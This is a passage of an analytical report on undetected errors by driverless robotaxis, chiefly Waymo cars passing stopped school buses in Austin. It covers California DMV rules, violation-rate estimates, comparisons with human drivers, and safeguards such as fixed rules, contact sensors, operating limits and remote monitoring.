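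California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for commercial service. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car can issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance". The officer records the alleged violation, time, place and licence plate, and confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it urgent because the car seemed to endanger people. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data.

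This gives officers a formal way to report a violation that harmed nobody. But an officer must observe the violation, and the rules do not make clear whether watching a recording counts. An officer who has not stopped the car must also send the notice within 72 hours of the incident. Footage that took as long to arrive as some of Austin's did in November 2025 would come too late.

Companies must also file quarterly reports on the miles their cars drive and on any cars that become immobilised. California therefore routinely collects data on immobilised cars, but not on cars that kept driving when they should have stopped.

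Another provision may reveal more uncounted errors. If the DMV receives a credible report of an incident, including one posted publicly online, it can require the company to identify every incident of the same type. One reported violation could then lead to a search of the whole fleet's logs. Someone would still have to witness and report the first violation, and the company would have to know how to find similar events in its data.

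The rules also allow the DMV to restrict a fleet immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did when it barred Waymo from California's freeways in November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a driver had filmed one of the two incidents the agency cited. Waymo issued its closed-lane recall days later. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that it came with a second recall over manual traffic control, which usually means directions from people such as police officers.

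### Nineteen violations out of how many?

Austin's total of 19 violations in autumn 2025 doesn't show how often the cars passed stopped buses. They may have passed one in ten of the stopped buses they encountered or one in ten thousand, and those rates would call for very different responses.

The closest thing to a public count of school bus encounters is a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, quoted by Blad: "We safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States". If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, and Austin, with about 200 of Waymo's 3,067 cars, had a proportionate share, then its cars had between 130 and 590 encounters a week. At 1.5 violations a week, their rate of illegally passing a bus was between one in 390 and one in 87 encounters.

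This is only a rough guide. Peña did not define an encounter, so the term may include buses that were moving or had their signals off. If only one encounter in five involved active signals, the failure rate for those encounters would be five times as high. Austin's cars may also have met more or fewer buses than average.

A proper estimate requires the number of buses with active signals that the cars met, by city and by software version. Outside Austin, it also has to allow for buses without cameras:

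violations per encounter = recorded violations ÷ (encounters × share of encounters with a camera-equipped bus × share of passes the cameras record)

Suppose a city records ten violations, a quarter of the encounters involve a bus with cameras, and those cameras record 80 percent of illegal passes. The true number of violations is then probably about 50.

Without this information, counts from different cities are not comparable. Los Angeles's school district told Blad it had no documented violations around its buses. That could mean Waymo's cars drove better there, or that fewer buses had cameras. Published counts differ even within one city. Blad reported nine violations in Atlanta, and Claims Journal later reported six.

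Waymo probably has much of the missing data. It told NHTSA about "increased rates" of passing school buses, so it must have had a way to count these events and something to divide them by.

If Waymo released its own list of violations, researchers could compare it with the bus cameras' list and estimate how many events appear on neither. Biologists use the same method to count animals. For two lists that miss events independently,

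total events ≈ (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

Suppose Waymo's logs contain 20 violations, the cameras recorded 18, and 12 appear in both. The two lists contain 26 different violations, but the formula gives a total of 30, so about four went unrecorded. If the same conditions, such as a truck blocking the view, cause both systems to miss an event, the true number would be higher.

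Even the count of known entries into closed freeway lanes depends largely on Waymo. No system like bus cameras covers every construction zone, so if Waymo's monitoring misses an entry, only a passenger or a road worker may know about it.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is that its cars are safer than human drivers. In January 2026 it told Fox 7 Austin that its vehicles have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians compared to human benchmarks". It also aims to outperform human drivers around school buses, and Peña said he was confident it already does.

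A peer-reviewed study supports the claim about injuries, though Waymo's own researchers wrote it. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which is the same twelvefold difference. If the benchmarks are fair, this is a large benefit, and it matters to whether Waymo should operate at all.

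But such a comparison shows very little about rare unrecognised failures. An illegal pass that injures nobody does not count as an injury crash for a robotaxi or a human driver, so a fleet could start passing every school bus it met without any immediate change in its injury rate. The study's data also end in January 2025, seven months before the software release that Waymo blamed for the school-bus violations, so its averages cannot reflect any defect that release introduced.

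Waymo made a narrower comparison after the Santa Monica collision. In a statement quoted by Blad, it said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its "peer-reviewed model". This supports the view that the car reacted quickly, but the comparison is with a human "in this same situation", which seems to assume the same speed when the child appeared. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars near a school might have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in such places.

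Waymo compares less favourably with human drivers on passing stopped school buses than on injuries, but the comparison does not clearly count against it. Human drivers plainly break this law often, as five did on East Oltorf Street after the Waymo car had stopped. But neither Waymo's claim to be better nor the opposite claim is based on a proper rate, which would require knowing how many stopped buses each group meets.

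The district replies that a good average doesn't excuse breaking the law. Passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every state, and a driver with a spotless record still gets a ticket. Austin ISD asked Waymo to suspend service at school travel times until it could guarantee compliance. Four days later, Topka of NHTSA asked whether the company had suspended service or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asked what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is documented proof that its software is breaking traffic laws.

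The best argument for Waymo's refusal is that stopping during the district's hours, which add up to more than eight a day, would have led some riders to switch to human drivers. If Waymo's injury figures hold in Austin, that could have meant more injured pedestrians, even with fewer illegal passes.

But Koopman noted that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school travel hours, instead of withdrawing the cars or running them as usual. Waymo would have paid for the drivers, and riders would not have had to switch to human-driven cars. Waymo's low injury rate is a good reason to keep the service running, but it does not justify leaving a known violation uncorrected when a safety driver could have prevented it.

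## Safeguards that do not depend on the vehicle noticing its error

A safety driver can notice an error that the car's software misses. Koopman argued that Cruise took its safety drivers out of the cars too early, and that one of them could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. But a robotaxi with a paid driver loses most of its commercial advantage. A company can get some of the same protection more cheaply by making the car wait for a human after a collision, fitting sensors that bypass the driving software, setting certain rules in advance, restricting where and when the cars drive, or having someone else look for errors.

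### Waiting for a human after a collision

Under this safeguard, a car that has touched a person or an unidentified object must stay where it is until a human confirms that it can move. The software must detect the contact, but it does not have to work out what the car hit or where.

The rule would very probably have kept the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, though it would not have prevented the first impact. The car had already registered a collision and stopped, and remote staff had live video within five seconds. Cruise's recall changed its collision detection software instead.

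The obvious drawback is a blocked road, which Koopman thought acceptable for a brief wait. Crashes are infrequent enough to support his view. NHTSA expects companies to report roughly 5,400 ADS crashes a year, or about 15 a day across the country. If every car involved waited ten minutes, the waits would total two and a half hours a day nationwide. The true total would be higher, because cars would also wait after light contacts that nobody has to report, but it would still be modest.

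Requiring human confirmation puts a heavy load on remote staff when cars need it for something common, such as the dark traffic signals in San Francisco's power cut. Waymo had introduced those checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. Koopman told Fortune that the resulting disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Some of the stopped cars also blocked one another. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Zoox told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, which partly addresses the staffing problem.

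A disaster would be harder to manage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the road. In an earthquake, many cars might hit debris just as they lost contact with remote staff, so the rule needs a way for someone at the scene to clear the car.

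Police can sometimes drive a robotaxi out of the way themselves. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The Texas Tribune reports that an officer got into the car and drove it to a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. The ambulance had to find another route, though local officials did not think the encounter had significantly hindered the response. After a collision, an officer could move the car in the same way once someone had looked under it.

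None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey described a rule of this kind. Waymo's cars do nearly the opposite. They pull over without waiting for staff, as the Cruise car did, and Waymo's letter mentions no exception for a collision with a person. Waymo may have an unpublished exception, and its software may locate impacts better than Cruise's did.

A human can also clear a car wrongly, as the agent did on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A company could reduce that risk by requiring the agent, after a collision, to mark the injured person's location on the video before the car can move. An agent who could not find the person would have to keep the car still.

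### Sensors that bypass the driving software

A pressure strip in the bumper or a sensor pointed at the ground beneath the car can keep a stopped car in place without relying on the software that classifies objects. Such a sensor under the Cruise car would only have needed to detect that something was there.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar but much less serious incident 19 months later. On 8 May 2025, someone on an electric scooter hit an empty, stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car began to move but did not touch the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, says that below 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph), the software could lose track of a person lying next to the car. Software from two companies had now lost track of someone on the ground beside a car that was about to move, so the weakness was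 probably not unique to Cruise.

In the same report, Zoox described a "separate, parallel system that detects impacts" and notifies its remote staff. As described, the system does not hold the car still. Zoox mentioned the system to explain why the defect posed no risk at higher speeds, and did not specify whether it had detected the scooter.

The recall remedy was a software update. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication for insurers, reports that the update improves tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevents the car from moving when someone is close. The change is sensible, but the software still has to detect the person.

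Separate sensors would add to the cost of every car, and they would produce false alarms from rubbish, slush and stray animals. When the car is stationary, a false alarm causes little more than a short wait and some work for an agent. A false alarm could be dangerous if the sensor could stop a moving car, because a driver behind might run into it. Companies could avoid most of that danger by using such sensors only to keep a stopped car from setting off.

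Contact sensors would help less in the other cases. They could alert a company that its car had brushed a chain at 2 mph, which would at least put the event on record. They would not help with a school bus or a closed lane, because the car touches nothing.

### Rules that the planner cannot outweigh

If the software ranks paths by their total penalties, other penalties can outweigh even a large one for passing a school bus. In a hypothetical case where the penalty is 50 for passing the bus and 60 for blocking traffic, the car will pass. Raising the penalty for passing to 500 makes this much less likely, but a fixed rule is stronger because it removes every path past the bus before the software compares penalties.

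Waymo's November 2025 fix was a step towards a fixed rule, but Waymo did not claim that the duty to wait would override everything else. A complete rule would have prevented the cases in which cars stopped for a bus, recognised its signals and then drove off.

Any such rule works only when the software recognizes the situation it covers. "Never move past an extended stop arm" has no effect unless the software determines that a stop arm is extended. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 loading buses, ten because of bad priorities and ten because the software missed the signals. A perfect rule would prevent only the first ten violations.

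The school-bus cases probably include both kinds, since Waymo said that its car in Atlanta could not see the signals. On East Oltorf Street, the agent answered "No," telling the software that the condition did not hold.

A company can make the rule more reliable by basing it on something easier to detect. Koopman's suggestion to treat every stopped school bus as loading has this advantage, because a bus is much larger than its stop arm. The rule could also stay in force from when the software first sees the signals until the bus drives away, even if a passing truck briefly hides the stop arm.

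The San Antonio flood is an even stronger case for a fixed rule. The software had already classed the water as possibly impassable, so a rule to stop for such water would not have required it to detect anything more. A rule against driving into tall solid objects would also have kept the car in Phoenix from hitting the utility pole, whatever the pole's damage score, if the software had measured the pole's height correctly.

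Fixed rules can keep a car stopped when it should move, such as when a school bus breaks down with its stop arm out or a police officer waves traffic past it. Someone must be able to release the car, and that person may be wrong. Requiring two agents to agree would slow the release, but these situations should be rare. Zoox's update to keep its cars from moving when someone is close seems to be a fixed rule, though the company has not published what can override it.

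### Limits on where and when the cars drive

Operators can keep cars off particular streets or suspend service at particular times, for example to prevent cars from passing school buses. This safeguard works however badly the software misjudges a situation, as long as people know roughly where or when the danger will arise. Waymo used it after the flood and the freeway incidents. Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the scooter crash and resumed only after installing new software on 21 May, 13 days later.

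Waymo refused to do the same around Austin's school buses. On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD demanded that the company stop operating during school travel times, which total just over eight hours a day, until it had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district wanted an answer by the end of that day. Waymo replied by asking for a meeting and kept operating during those hours.

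Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). When reporters asked about the request, Waymo replied that its updates had meaningfully improved performance. On 5 December, Axios reported that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

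The first reason was plausible in November, when every recorded violation could have involved the old software. It was much weaker by 5 December, after an updated car had passed a bus. According to Blad, another Waymo car drove through an opposing lane on 19 December as a child was about to cross to a waiting bus. The remaining reason was the comparison with human drivers, for which Waymo had not published a rate.

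Waymo later applied a stricter standard to freeways. It told NHTSA in its recall report that it had restricted freeway driving in May 2026 "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". By that standard, it should have paused at school times once updated cars began passing buses, since at least one cause evidently remained. That pause would have been harder on riders, however, because a car kept off the freeway can often take another road, whereas pausing during the district's hours would have closed the whole Austin service for a third of each school day.

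The lost service looks smaller over a full year. Assuming 175 school days, the district's hours make up about 16 percent of the year. Austin had about 200 of Waymo's 3,067 cars, so the request covered roughly 1 percent of the fleet's available hours. The share of rides would have been higher, because those hours include the rush hours. Waymo may also have worried about other cities. Atlanta's schools made the same request, and a halt in every city would have removed the full 16 percent of the fleet's available hours.

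Granting the district's request would have prevented a handful of violations. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets, about six for violations after its letter. Most of those six, including the one on East Oltorf Street, probably fell within the requested hours, when the buses are busiest.

Austin ISD repeated its request in January and was still considering legal action. It had few other options, because Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. State rules due to take effect at the end of May 2026 require companies to certify in writing that their vehicles can comply with traffic law. California's DMV, by contrast, could order Waymo off the freeways.

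A narrower limit might have satisfied both sides. School buses follow planned routes, so Waymo could have kept its cars off particular streets for a few minutes around each scheduled stop. The district would have had to share its timetables, and the limit would have failed whenever a bus ran late. Neither side seems to have proposed this in public.

### Watching the cars

People who watch a car do not have to wait for its software to contact them, but the number of people a company would need makes this difficult.

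Of the seven companies, only Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey how many remote staff it has on duty. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents for 3,000 cars. The 70 include the team that responds to collisions. The 3,000 include parked cars, so the number of moving cars per agent is lower than these totals suggest. Waymo treats its exact ratio as confidential. Markey's office found no U.S. federal standards for remote assistance. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars before it loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

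Waymo can manage with 70 people because they only answer questions. It told the senator that requests do not grow in proportion to miles driven, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. Continuous watching, however, takes more work with every added car. If 3,000 cars ran around the clock with one watcher each, and each watcher worked 37.5 hours a week, Waymo would need about 13,400 watchers. With three cars per watcher, it would need about 4,500. Claims Journal has run a headline about reported plans for a fleet of 20,000 cars. That fleet would need about 465 people on duty at Waymo's ratio of one agent per 43 cars, and nearly 6,700 at one watcher per three cars.

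Watchers would also have almost nothing to do. Suppose again that a car makes one error every 10,000 miles. Waymo's cars each averaged about 1,300 miles a week, so a person who watched one car for 37.5 hours a week would see an error about once every eight months. Few people could stay alert with so little to do. Companies already worry about the attention of even those staff who answer questions from the cars. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla uses software to detect distraction.

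Even an alert watcher would be too slow for some errors. Nobody in Arizona could have prevented the Cruise car's first impact, for example. But a watcher might well stop a car that has paused beside a school bus or is creeping towards a chain. For that, a company would have to give staff who currently wait for requests a control for halting the car. Tesla wrote that its agents "do not connect to vehicles at will".

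Selective watching would take far less staff time. A car could alert an agent whenever its software recognised a school bus, however confident it was about what to do next, so it would not have to detect its own error. If Waymo's cars have between 2,000 and 9,000 school-bus encounters a week, and each takes a minute to watch, agents would spend between 33 and 150 hours a week watching them. Spread over 40 hours of school-bus traffic, that would occupy an average of at most four people, with more needed at the busiest times. The software would still have to recognise the bus, and a watcher could still misread the scene.

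### Searching the logs afterwards

Companies can also look for errors after the event, when there is no hurry. They can use footage of what happened next, which may show workers in a lane that the software had classed as open ten seconds earlier. They can also run a newer or larger model over the old video, or compare their logs with outside records, such as Austin's list of citations.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes a Zoox robotaxi that made a wide right turn on 26 August 2025 and stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then monitored its field data for similar behaviour, and by 5 December it had identified 62 cases in which a car had crossed a lane line unnecessarily near an intersection. None led to a collision, so crash reports would not have revealed them.

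The larger sample also showed that there was more than one cause. In some cases the software had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, and in others the route had changed unexpectedly. Some cars had tried clumsily to avoid blocking cross traffic. This resembles Waymo's trouble with school buses, because in both cases software meant to keep a car out of other people's way had put it somewhere worse. Zoox fixed some of the causes on 7 November and more on 19 December, almost four months after the first event.

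This kind of search costs less than continuous watching, and Waymo's field monitoring appears to do something similar. It cannot undo the first error, and someone has to decide what to search for. It can also miss the same things the car missed. For example, a search for cars that moved while the software had recorded an extended stop arm will miss every case where the software never recorded the arm.

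### Which safeguard would have helped in which case

In the table, D marks an entry documented by a published record of what happened, and J marks a judgment about what the safeguard would have done.

| Case | Human confirmation | Separate sensors | Fixed rule | Limits on driving | Outside observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Probably prevents the dragging (J) | Probably prevent the dragging (J) | Prevents the dragging if the car must stay still after any contact (J) | Little effect (J) | Staff saw the dragging live, but too late (D) |
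| Cars that stopped for school buses and then passed them, 2025 | No effect without a collision (J) | No effect (J) | Prevents the pass if the software recognises the signals (J) | Prevent passes during the hours Austin requested (J) | Bus cameras recorded violations afterwards (D) |
| East Oltorf Street, January 2026 | An agent gave the wrong answer (D) | No effect (J) | Prevents the pass if an agent cannot release the car (J) | Prevent the pass (J) | Video recorded the pass (D) |
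| Utility pole, 2024 | Too late (J) | Too late (J) | Prevents the collision if the rule ignores the damage score (J) | Waymo added hard edges to its maps (D) | A watcher might stop the car (J) |
| Chains and gates, from 2022 | Too late (J) | Reveal light contacts (J) | Works only if the software detects the barrier (J) | Prevent collisions in any parking lots the cars avoid (J) | A watcher might stop the car (J) |
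| San Antonio flood, 2026 | No effect before the car enters the water (J) | A water sensor might react too late (J) | Prevents entry, since the software had detected the danger (J) | Waymo tightened its limits, but floodwater reached some cars in November (D) | A watcher might stop the car (J) |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | No effect without a collision (J) | No effect (J) | Works only if the software recognises the closure (J) | Waymo suspended freeway driving, and entries resumed after it returned (D) | A watcher might shorten the drive through the zone (J) |
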